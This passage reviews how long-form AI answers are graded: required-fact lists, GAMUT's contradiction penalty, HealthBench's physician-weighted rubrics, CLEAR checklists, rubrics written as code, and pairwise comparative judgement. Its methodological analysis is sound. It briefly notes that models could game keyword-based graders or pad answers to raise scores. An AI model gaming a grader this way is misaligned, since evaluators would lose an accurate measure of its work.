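Agreement was much weaker for single queries. The average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54, which means the automatic and human rankings agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of pairs. Errors on individual queries largely cancel out over the whole test, so the method is good enough to compare systems. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that it is not good enough to diagnose what is wrong with a particular answer.

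Much of the disagreement came from the lists rather than the grading. When GPT-4o graded answers against lists that people had edited, the average tau for single queries rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This suggests having people write the lists and GPT-4o grade the answers, because people write each list only once but every new answer needs grading. GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. On the edited lists, it marked 19 percent of the facts as partly supported, compared with 7 percent for the assessors, and partial support earns nothing under the main score.

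### Drawing required facts from sources

TREC's lists come from documents, but a model can also write criteria from the query alone. Farzi and Dietz did this for the same evaluation in *TREMA-UNH at TREC*. ChatGPT wrote ten questions for each query, and other models graded how well an answer addressed them. For a query about whether sexual assault is a social injustice, one question asked about the role of the media. A question like this gives a topic but not the correct answer, so it leaves a lot to the judge. Several systems had answered the query by just restating it as a sentence. In one attempt, a small Llama 3 model gave that sentence full marks on five of the ten questions.

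Jafari and colleagues have the most developed method for drawing required facts from sources without human assessors. They first search for documents about the prompt, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google for LongFact questions. A language model then extracts facts from each passage. The same fact often appears in several passages, so they group similar facts and keep one from each group.

A judge then gives every fact two ratings from 1 to 5. Relevance is how directly the fact helps to answer the prompt, and salience is how central it is to the subject. The ratings produce an importance score:

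importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

Here α and β set the weight of each rating (this β is unrelated to the one in the F formula). The highest-ranked facts become the required facts, and weighted recall is:

weighted recall = total importance of the required facts stated ÷ total importance of all required facts

In the Halvorsen example, the biography stated five of the eight required facts, so its ordinary recall was 0.625. Suppose that α and β are both 1 and the judge gives the moss genus and the herbarium 5 on both ratings, so that each has an importance of 2. The year of death gets 4 and 4, for an importance of 1.5, and each of the five facts in the biography gets 4 and 3, for an importance of 1.25. Weighted recall is then 6.25 ÷ 11.75, or 0.53, which is lower than ordinary recall because the missing facts, especially the two about botany, have higher importance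 than the stated ones.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on the 183 people from the FActScore study, with an average of 11.4 required facts per person. Recall ranged from 3.0 percent for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and precision ranged from 6.3 to 14.1 percent.

These numbers are hard to trust. Min and colleagues measured ChatGPT's precision at 58 percent on the same people in 2023, also using Wikipedia, while GPT-4o mini scored 13 percent here. FActScore leaves out people whom the model declined to write about, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The search may have returned the wrong passages, or the judge may have been too strict. The lists may also contain details that few good short biographies would include, because the instructions for extracting facts tell the model to look for "something unusual about the topic" and avoid general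 statements.

The relative results are more believable. Models were better at stating the few most important facts than at covering the full list, as a reasonable writer with limited space would be. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That was true of the biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

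Any method of this type depends on the accuracy of its sources. Dejl and colleagues warn that if those sources contain misinformation, a model may lose marks for correctly leaving it out.

### Matching a fact to a text

Once the list exists, the judge has to find each fact in a text that may express it differently. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about European film directors. The reference answer includes Federico Fellini and his film *8½*. A model's answer mentions "Il Maestro" and "Eight and a Half", so a program that looks for Fellini's name will miss him. The same program might give credit for Ingmar Bergman because the answer mentions his son.

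LongRecall splits the answer into statements, then checks the required facts one at a time. For each fact, it first finds statements with similar wording and asks a language model whether they imply the fact. If they don't, it looks for statements with a similar meaning and asks again. A simpler method is to put all the required facts and statements into a single prompt and ask the model to match them.

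Ardestani and colleagues compared the two methods, running both on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On questions whose answers are lists of names, LongRecall's matches had an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for the single prompt. On questions written by experts, the scores were 0.53 and 0.42. The researchers scored both methods against verdicts from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, after finding that it agreed closely with their own judgements on a sample.

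Dejl and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested three ways to find information in a set of source texts that an answer had left out. The first compared individual statements, the second generated questions and compared the answers found in each text, and the third used a single prompt. They already knew something about how complete the test answers were, for example from people's records of whether an answer used one or both of two conflicting passages. The best single-prompt version was consistent with this information 85 percent of the time, and the best question-based version 81 percent. Comparing individual statements was the least reliable, probably because the model was given each statement without its context.

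Length may explain why the single prompt did so much better in the second study. Ardestani and colleagues found that with long lists, the model often matched a required fact with itself instead of with anything in the answer. Dejl and colleagues shortened their source texts first and used newer models. Even so, irrelevant details in the longer texts seemed to interfere more with the single-prompt method, and its results depended more on the model.

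Recall, like precision, depends on how finely a method divides the content. Dejl and colleagues used two methods to score the same answers, written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The answers scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the single prompt, probably because the questions covered more small facts.

Graders sometimes disagree about what counts as stating a fact. In one of Ardestani and colleagues' examples, an answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but did not mention Luzerne County, which was part of the required fact. People accepted the answer, but the language models rejected it. An evaluator who cares about the county could avoid the dispute by listing the county as a separate criterion.

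### Lists with options and ordered steps

Some questions don't fit the format described so far, in which each required fact is a separate item that an answer either states or omits. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names a few, but no particular dish is required. When the question is how to make a dish, an answer that includes every step can still be wrong if the steps are out of order.

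GAMUT, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues at Meta published in August 2026, deals with both cases. It has 1,813 questions that a person might ask while looking at something, most of them about photographs from smart glasses. In one example, the photograph shows jollof rice, and the question is what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it.

Chen and colleagues first write each rubric as a description of the structure of a good answer, using five types of item. Fixed rules then turn these items into a flat list of criteria that a judge can check one by one.

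| Type of item | What it covers | Criteria it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as the name of the dish | One |
| Strict list | A set in which every item is required, such as core ingredients | One for each item |
| Flexible list | A pool of options, of which the answer needs enough | "At least N of the following", plus credit for more |
| Process | Steps in a fixed order | One for each step, plus one or two for the order |
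| Relationship | A connection or contrast, such as why a lead-based glaze runs in the kiln | One for the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection |

A list or process can also include a broader point that isn't in any single item, such as that a certain dish nearly always contains red meat. This point becomes a separate criterion.

Every item belongs to one of three tiers. "Answer-Critical" items are necessary for a correct answer, "Valuable" items make it noticeably better, and "Context" items are useful background. Criteria for an item's basic requirement stay in its tier, and criteria for optional extras go one tier lower.

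For example, an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes produces one Answer-Critical criterion, "mention at least 2 of the following", which lists all seven, and seven Valuable criteria, one for each dish. An answer that names any two of the dishes meets the main requirement and two of the seven extras, so two answers can get the same score with no dish in common. For lists of more than seven items, the extras are higher thresholds instead, such as five of twelve and then all twelve. These thresholds are bundled criteria, but they are easier to judge than most because the judge only has to count items on a given list. A dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score, even if the model made it up.

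For a process, the criterion about order applies only to the steps the answer includes, because missing steps already fail their own criteria. Taken literally, this means an answer with only one step passes the order criterion.

Chen and colleagues report that 98 percent of the questions need something besides simple facts, and that 86 percent need a flexible list. These proportions would probably be lower for biographies, where most required facts are simple, but a biography that must mention some of a novelist's lesser-known books also needs a flexible list.

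### Penalising a falsehood more than an omission

Unlike ordinary recall, GAMUT scores a wrong fact lower than a missing one. The judge gives each criterion one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. An answer that names the right genus of a plant but not the species partly meets a criterion that asks for the species. An answer that names the wrong genus contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of criteria with each verdict, the score for a tier is:

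tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

Each contradicted criterion subtracts two points from the numerator and counts as two criteria in the denominator. The score is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and −1 if it contradicts every one.

Suppose a tier has ten criteria. An answer meets six, partly meets two, misses one and gets the last one wrong. The table compares this answer with two others that differ only in how they handle the last criterion.

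| Last criterion | M | P | S | C | Tier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45 |
| Left out | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
| Met | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |

A correct statement would gain 0.10 over saying nothing, and a false one would lose about 0.25. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore include the fact only if its answer has at least a 71 percent chance of being correct. Under ordinary recall, it should always guess. If all eight facts were in one tier, the same formula would reduce the Halvorsen biography's score from 0.625 to 0.33 because of its wrong year of death.

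Chen and colleagues justify their choice of a penalty of 2 only in general terms, saying that a confident falsehood should be penalized more than a cautious omission. A wrong dose in a medical answer might deserve a much larger penalty, and a slightly wrong founding date a smaller one.

The final score is a weighted average of the three tier scores, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. If a question has no criteria in a tier, the other tiers share its weight. Fixed weights prevent a long list of minor background facts from outweighing the essential ones. All criteria within a tier count equally, so if a strict list of twelve ingredients is in the same tier as the name of the dish, the name counts for one-thirteenth of that tier's score.

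### GAMUT scores in August 2026

The table shows results for six of the 14 models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The last two columns give the share of criteria that each model missed or contradicted when it answered from the photograph.

| Model | Score with photograph | Score with text only | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 73.7 | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 38.6% | 2.6% |
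| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 66.2 | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 58.5 | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 56.5 | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 17.7 | 68.3% | 8.3% |

All 14 models had at least four omissions for every contradiction. This pattern is more useful than the ranking, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. The gap is partly due to GAMUT only detecting falsehoods about facts on its list, but it is large enough to show that a precision score would miss most of what was wrong with these answers.

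Penalizing contradictions more than omissions affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 4.8 met 45 percent, yet Opus scored higher. In a rough calculation that ignores the tiers, Opus leads by about 46 to 43 with the penalty, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead by about 58 to 52 if contradictions lost no more points than omissions.

The text-only version has 1,806 questions and is closer to writing a report or article. Each question names its subject, so the model no longer has to recognise it, and the criterion for identifying it is dropped. Chen and colleagues say that having to recognise the subject lowers nearly every model's score by a roughly constant 10 to 20 points. The gains varied more than that suggests, since GPT-4o gained 22 points and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 7, which narrowed the gap between them from 19 points to 3. Opus also fell from third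 place to fifth, though the broad order of strong and weak models stayed the same. The best score was 73.7, so misreading photographs does not explain all the omissions.

The strongest judges gave similar scores. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no score differed by more than 1.8 points. Neither noticeably favoured its own answers. Qwen3-VL 235B, a weaker open model, gave every model a higher score, by about 4 to 11 points. The largest increase went to its own answers and the second largest to those of a smaller Qwen model, which suggests some favouritism, although Chen and colleagues say no judge favoured itself. Changing the judge also can't correct any bias in the criteria, which Gemini 3.1 Pro first drafted.

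Unlike the original TREC score, GAMUT has no length allowance, so a model can raise its score by adding facts it is fairly sure of, even if the answer becomes tedious. The average question has 15 criteria. That may be reasonable for a written guide to jollof rice, but someone who asks their smart glasses about a plate of food might prefer an answer that leaves several out.

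## Weighted criteria written by experts

An expert who writes a rubric by hand can weight each criterion by how much harm a mistake could do. A pharmacist, for example, can make a warning about kidney disease count for more than the rest of the answer combined. GAMUT's fixed penalty and the Pyramid method's popularity weights don't reflect this potential harm.

The main argument for having professionals write the criteria is that they know which facts matter in practice and which mistakes are dangerous. They also know things that no list of facts contains, such as when an answer should ask for more information and how early a warning has to appear. They can assign points to each criterion, and other people can read and dispute those points.

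Writing rubrics is slow. Sharma and colleagues worked for more than 2,800 hours on the rubrics for their 101 research tasks, or about 28 hours per task.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

The best-known rubrics of this kind are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model must write the next reply. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of its medical content, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for these conversations, an average of almost ten per conversation.

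Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good reply does and negative for something it should avoid. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a UK government software collection, gives the example of a diabetic woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about the dose. It loses 2 points for being too technical and 8 for inventing clinical information.

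Completeness accounts for 39 percent of HealthBench's criteria and accuracy for 33 percent. Another 16 percent concern context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important. The rest concern clear communication and following instructions.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, on which physicians strongly agreed, apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it used, 85 percent were specific to one conversation, and 30 percent described something to avoid.

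### Scoring a reply with a penalty

The judge, a language model, considers one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets it. The score is then:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ total positive points in the rubric

Penalties lower the top of this fraction but not the bottom, so a reply that earns every positive point and no penalties scores 1.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. A clinician's patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure is still falling after receiving clotting factor. Reply A in the table has the scores that Ravichandran and colleagues gave their own company's medical assistant. Reply B is an invented version that opens by telling the clinician to call the emergency team.

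| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | −3 | 17 |
| Score | | −0.12 | 0.68 |

One sentence of advice to call for help raises the score by 0.80, because the rubric rewards the advice and penalizes its absence. A reply that gave the advice too late, such as in the tenth sentence, would get neither the reward nor the penalty and would score 7 ÷ 25, or 0.28.

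However, an empty reply would score −0.40, because it also fails to tell anyone to call for help. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarize medical evidence, rules out criteria like this. Before using a rubric, its author gives the judge an empty answer, and the judge must return "not met" for every criterion. This check would allow a penalty for recommending something dangerous, but not one for failing to mention something.

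*EvidenceAgentBench* also shows how a rubric's author can make the penalty for an error larger than the reward for getting the main result right. A summary loses 6 points for an invented citation and earns 5 for correctly stating both the direction of a treatment's effect and the estimate of its size. These weights are not yet expert judgements, because physicians are still reviewing the author's draft rubrics.

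Evaluators must also decide how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging, so a harmful reply gets the same score as a useless one. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores and only limits the final average to between 0 and 1. The average of replies A and B is 0.34 under the first rule and 0.28 under the second.

### Checking the judge against physicians

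HealthBench includes a separate set of physicians' verdicts for testing the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with one criterion. At least two physicians graded each case.

Macro-F1 measures how well the judge agrees with the physicians. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying criteria that a reply meets and one for identifying criteria it does not meet. Simple agreement would be misleading because 77 percent of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would score 77 percent. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

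HealthBench's own judge scored 0.709, according to Sharma and colleagues. Even a very good judge could not score 1, because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of cases.

A more basic limitation is that this check covers only the 34 consensus criteria. It provides no direct evidence about how well the judge applies the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, which make up most of the test and are the main reason for hiring experts.

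### HealthBench scores

OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 percent for GPT-4o and 59.8 percent for o3. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0 percent and o3 scored 31.6 percent. Ravichandran and colleagues list later scores on this hard set of 46 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-5.1 and 42 percent for GPT-5.2.

Physicians also wrote replies. Those written without AI scored 13 percent. Those written with access to models from April 2025 scored 48 percent, about the same as the 49 percent those models scored alone.

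One likely reason for the physicians' low score is that busy doctors write short replies, while the largest group of criteria rewards completeness. The score therefore does not show that a chatbot is a better doctor. It still raises doubt about whether expert rubrics describe what experts consider a good answer. Either the physicians wrote much less than they would want a patient to read, or the rubrics require more than a good reply needs.

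Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. o3 scored about 50 percent instead of 60 when Inspect Evals ran it on 250 of the conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On the hard set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20 percent, compared with OpenAI's figure of 2. These gaps are much too large to come from the choice of 250 conversations alone, so the change of judge is a more likely cause. Yet the maintainers found no significant difference between three possible judges when they tested them against the physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria. Judges that perform similarly on those criteria can apparently still give quite different scores on the whole test.

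OpenAI followed this test with HealthBench Professional in 2026. Its 525 cases are all based on what clinicians ask at work, whereas the original also includes questions from the public. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of healthcare tests that includes HealthBench Professional, describes a similar method, with a separate physician-written rubric for each case. The main change to the scoring is an adjustment for length, so scores on the two tests can't be compared directly.

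OpenAI still uses both. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes them as ways to measure progress and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performs close to the company's frontier models on health.

### ResearchRubrics

Sharma and colleagues apply the same approach to research reports on subjects such as history, business planning and consumer advice. Their 101 tasks have 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per task. One person proposes a task and its rubric, a second reviews them until both agree, and a third makes the final changes.

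These rubric writers are experts in a looser sense than HealthBench's physicians. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. The writers chose subjects they were familiar with, but they did not have to be historians to write the rubric for a history report.

Criteria are worth between −5 and +5 points. Those worth ±4 or ±5 are "mandatory", meaning a report is seriously flawed if it gets them wrong. The rest are optional. The scoring formula is the same as HealthBench's, except that a report can get half the points for partly meeting a criterion.

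The word "mandatory" is a little misleading, because a report can miss a mandatory criterion and still score high under the formula. If a rubric has 80 positive points, a report that misses only one mandatory criterion worth 5 points scores 75 ÷ 80, or 0.94. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60 percent could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish. Readers need to see the results for mandatory criteria separately to tell which it is.

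They tested three research agents in 2025:

| System | With half points | Without half points | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 7,519 words |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 6,270 words |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 1,829 words |

Perplexity's reports were about a quarter as long as Gemini's, which probably explains part of the gap, since a short report has less room to meet 26 criteria.

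The systems most often missed implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed reader would expect even though the request doesn't mention them. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment probably also wants to know its side effects. Missed implicit requirements and failures to combine information from different sources together made up 45 to 50 percent of all failures in an average task. That figure overstates the weakness somewhat, because implicit requirements are one of the two most common types of criterion and would produce many failures even if the systems handled them fairly well.

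Most of the implicit requirements that the systems missed were optional. When they failed to follow an explicit request or connect their sources, the criterion was more often mandatory, so the most frequent failures were not always the most serious.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a rubric's wording affects how closely a judge agrees with people. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points of macro-F1, but when a language model rewrote the criteria with more qualifications and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points. They suggest the longer versions changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria.

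### ExpertLongBench and CLEAR

HealthBench's judge has to search a whole reply for whatever the criterion describes, and often has to decide without a reference whether it is correct. Ruan and colleagues' ExpertLongBench avoids both problems. It has one checklist for each type of document instead of each request, and a human-written reference document for every task. Experts developed the checklists for six of the 11 document types, and the researchers expanded existing evaluation guidelines for the other five.

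The checklist for summarizing a legal case has 26 items, such as the cause of action, the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the claimant wants. Writing this checklist took more than ten hours, and even a skilled lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarize one complex case.

Their grading method, CLEAR, has three steps:

1. A language model reads the reference and copies out everything it contains on each item. If there is nothing on an item, it enters "N/A".
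2. Another model fills in the same checklist from the text under evaluation.
3. A judge compares the two checklists one item at a time.

Precision is the share of items for which the reference contains everything the text has, and recall is the share for which the text contains everything the reference has. The invented example below has three items.

| Item | Reference | Model's summary | Counts for precision | Counts for recall |
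|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of action | Unlawful search | Unlawful search | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy | Damages and an injunction | Damages | Yes | No |
| Legal basis | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment | No | No |

Precision is 2 ÷ 3, recall is 1 ÷ 3 and F1 is 0.44, even though the summary covers every item.

This all-or-nothing grading of items may partly explain why F1 scores on ExpertLongBench were so low. If an item in the reference contains six details and the text includes five of them, the text gets no recall credit for that item. Scores were lowest for long documents. No model reached 8 percent on statements of fact for legal cases, where the references averaged more than 5,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one).

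For summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, models that covered more of the checklist tended to have lower F1 scores. Ruan and colleagues suggest that these reports make it easy to see which topics a summary should include but hard to pick out the most important information on each one. A summary that covers the right topics but misses the most important information could mislead a reader who takes its completeness as a sign of quality.

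CLEAR depends on its first two steps copying out the right information. In checks on two types of document, the checklists filled in from references were more than 90 percent faithful and complete. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also agreed closely when they compared finished checklists. Comparing two short entries is probably easier than looking for a fact in a long document.

Like other checklists, the method misses errors about anything that isn't on the list. It also requires an expert to have done the task already, which, as Sharma and colleagues note, makes it hard to use for everyday research questions that have no reference answer.

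*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method that reduces experts' work by having a language model draw the criteria for each question from the requirements of an expert's answer. Experts needed to revise about 12 percent of these criteria. DeCE scores precision and recall separately. On legal questions, its scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for a language model that gave each answer a single overall score.

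### Structure, citations and format

Experts often care about how a document presents its facts. The haemophilia rubric requires a certain order, because advice to call for help is less useful at the end of a long reply. Sharma and colleagues include criteria for following a requested format, leaving out a topic the user doesn't want, and choosing language that suits the audience.

Plain code can check some of these requirements. It is faster and cheaper than a language model, and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But most structural criteria also involve meaning, so they work best when the evaluator splits them between code and a language model.

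| Requirement | Code can check | A judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Background comes before recommendations | The order of the headings | Whether each section matches its heading |
| Every factual paragraph has a citation | Whether each paragraph contains a citation and each citation has an entry in the source list | Which paragraphs are factual, and whether the sources support them |
| The call for help comes in the first two sentences | Which sentences come first | Whether they tell the reader to call for help |
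| The report leaves out a certain company | Whether the name appears | Whether the text refers to the company in another way |
| The report has a table and fewer than 800 words | Both | Whether the table is useful |

Dividing them also helps because citations are hard to judge, and code can at least check whether a citation is present. After adjusting for the number of criteria of each type, Sharma and colleagues found that the judge and people disagreed slightly more often about references and about combining sources than about other criteria.

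*InclusionMed* includes a test in which an agent succeeds only if its work passes both a program's checks on the workflow and a separate assessment against a rubric.

### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, every criterion adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, regardless of the other criteria. Experts don't always think this way. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) proposes writing rubrics as short computer programs, which can make one criterion depend on another. In one example, the program checks whether the question mentions a patient's penicillin allergy. If it does, the program rewards antibiotics that aren't penicillins and subtracts points for recommending amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, without a warning.

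The table extends this example to three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Weighted sum | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives: either of two safe antibiotics is enough | If each is worth 5 points, naming both earns 10 | Gives 5 points for naming one or both |
| Dependency: a dose counts only if the drug is safe | Gives points for the correct dose of amoxicillin | Gives no points for the dose |
| Override: recommending amoxicillin makes the whole answer unacceptable | Subtracts a fixed amount, which other points can outweigh | Sets the score to zero |

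A rubric's author can get around the first problem with a bundled criterion such as "names at least one of these two antibiotics". Bundling also works for the second, but the criterion gets longer each time, and the judge has to work out the logic as well as read the answer. An override is harder to imitate. The author could make the penalty larger than all the positive points combined, but would have to change it whenever someone added a criterion.

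Dhole and colleagues go further and remove the judge completely. A language model translates each criterion into Python code once, and the code then grades every answer. They tested this by having the programs choose the better of two texts:

| Test | Criteria in words, with a small model as judge | Best program | GPT-5.5 choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 52% | 53% | 64% |
| HelpSteer (general answers) | 62% | 75% | 79% |
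| ArgQuality (arguments) | 76% | 91% | 90% |

The fastest set of programs took less than a hundredth of a second per decision, about 192 times faster than the small model.

The "best program" is the best of nine versions for each test, which makes the results look more impressive than they are. Its advantage on HealthBench is too small to be meaningful with 255 pairs, and random choices would get about half of the pairs right. Dhole and colleagues also used only HealthBench's five broad categories, such as "accuracy" and "completeness", instead of the physicians' detailed criteria, so the experiment does not show whether code can check what a physician wrote about a particular patient.

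The comparison on ArgQuality depends heavily on how the judge records its verdicts. Yes-or-no verdicts often produced ties, which counted as mistakes. One small model was right 65 percent of the time with yes-or-no verdicts, but 90 percent of the time when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10, nearly matching the best program.

GPT-5.5's program for grading arguments relies on lists of words. "Because" and "given that" mark a reason, while "study" and "according to" mark evidence. A writer could include all of these without making a good argument, and Dhole and colleagues warn that models might learn to do so. The programs can also contain ordinary bugs. In one, the accuracy check has a stated maximum of 20 points, but its parts add up to only 19. But anyone who reads the program can find such a mistake, which is much harder to do with a language model's verdict.

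Evaluators can use a language model as the judge and a program to combine its verdicts. Several tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, do more than add up weighted scores. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, combines automatic tests with a rubric and a language-model judge, and any failed "blocking" check reduces the score to zero. GDP.pdf, which has questions about long documents, requires an answer to meet every criterion.

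That last rule suits work in which one mistake makes the result unusable, but it is very strict for long rubrics. If an answer has a 95 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it has a 60 percent chance of meeting all of them when there are ten. With 26 criteria, about the average in ResearchRubrics, the chance falls to 26 percent. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, because one wrong "not met" fails a perfect answer.

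## Comparing whole texts instead of ticking items

A rubric only covers qualities that somebody has written down. An experienced editor may see at once that one biography of Ines Halvorsen is better than another, perhaps because it explains why her moss genus mattered, but struggle to turn that judgement into criteria. With pairwise comparison, the editor only has to pick the better text and can take any quality into account.

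People also seem to compare texts more reliably than they score them. A strict teacher might give an essay 11 out of 20 and a lenient one 15, yet both may agree that it is better than another essay.

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, sets out a theory of how people compare two things. A person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next, so people sometimes disagree about which of two similar things is better. How often they prefer one to the other therefore shows how far apart the two are. Researchers later applied the theory to schoolwork. Alastair Pollitt's *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012) describes a version in which earlier results determine which pairs to compare next.

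In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report that two people agree about 85 percent of the time on which of two pieces of children's creative writing is better. Their organisation, which runs comparative judgement for schools, now uses AI judges too, which agree with people 82 to 83 percent of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that consistency is not enough, since a judge that only measured essay length would be very consistent.

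To turn wins and losses into a scale, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength. If texts A and B have strengths a and b, then:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose judges prefer biography A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. The model multiplies them, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time.

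### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two grading methods, comparing whole texts and scoring them with rubrics, on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a warrant agreement or drafting questions for a first interview with a client. The tasks came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, and each had an expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 criteria.

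Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Each prompt asked for the same level of work, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers per task at each level.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

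Yang and colleagues used a rank correlation and a win rate to measure how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels. For the rank correlation, they pooled all the judgements on a task. The correlation is 1 if the resulting order is the intended one, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. The win rate is the share of single pairs in which the higher-level answer won the comparison or got the higher rubric score, with ties counting as half.

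| Judge and measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Lawyers, win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Lawyers, median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, rank correlation | 0.421 | −0.250 |
| GPT-5.4, win rate | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, win rate | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Comparing whole texts recovered the intended order much better than using rubrics did, and took less than half as long. It also had a higher win rate than rubrics with all eight AI models that Yang and colleagues tried as judges.

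The lawyers' rank correlation looks more impressive than their win rate because it pools many judgements. In a single comparison, lawyers favoured the higher-level answer only two times in three. But each pair of levels on each task received 17 judgements on average, and if these were independent, the majority would be right about 93 percent of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores less, because having more lawyers apply the criteria won't separate the levels if the criteria themselves don't.

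About three quarters of the time, answers from two different levels got the same number of points on the same criterion. When the points differed, the higher-level answer did better only slightly more often than the lower-level one.

GPT-5.4 also deducted more points from higher-level texts, which offset their higher scores on positive criteria. From the lowest level to the highest, its average scores on positive criteria were 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, but its average deductions were 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 would have ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83 percent of tasks instead of 37 percent. The lawyers' scores changed much less without deductions, so a better rule for combining points would not have fixed their rubric results.

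### Were the "excellent" answers better?

These results show that comparison is the better method only if the answers labelled "excellent" really were better. Yang and colleagues had a legal expert look at the answers and asked GPT-5.4 to compare them. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. The GPT-5.4 check is also a pairwise comparison, so it can't show that the levels differed in ways a rubric should detect. If two answers make the same required points and one only discusses them at greater length, equal rubric scores may be correct.

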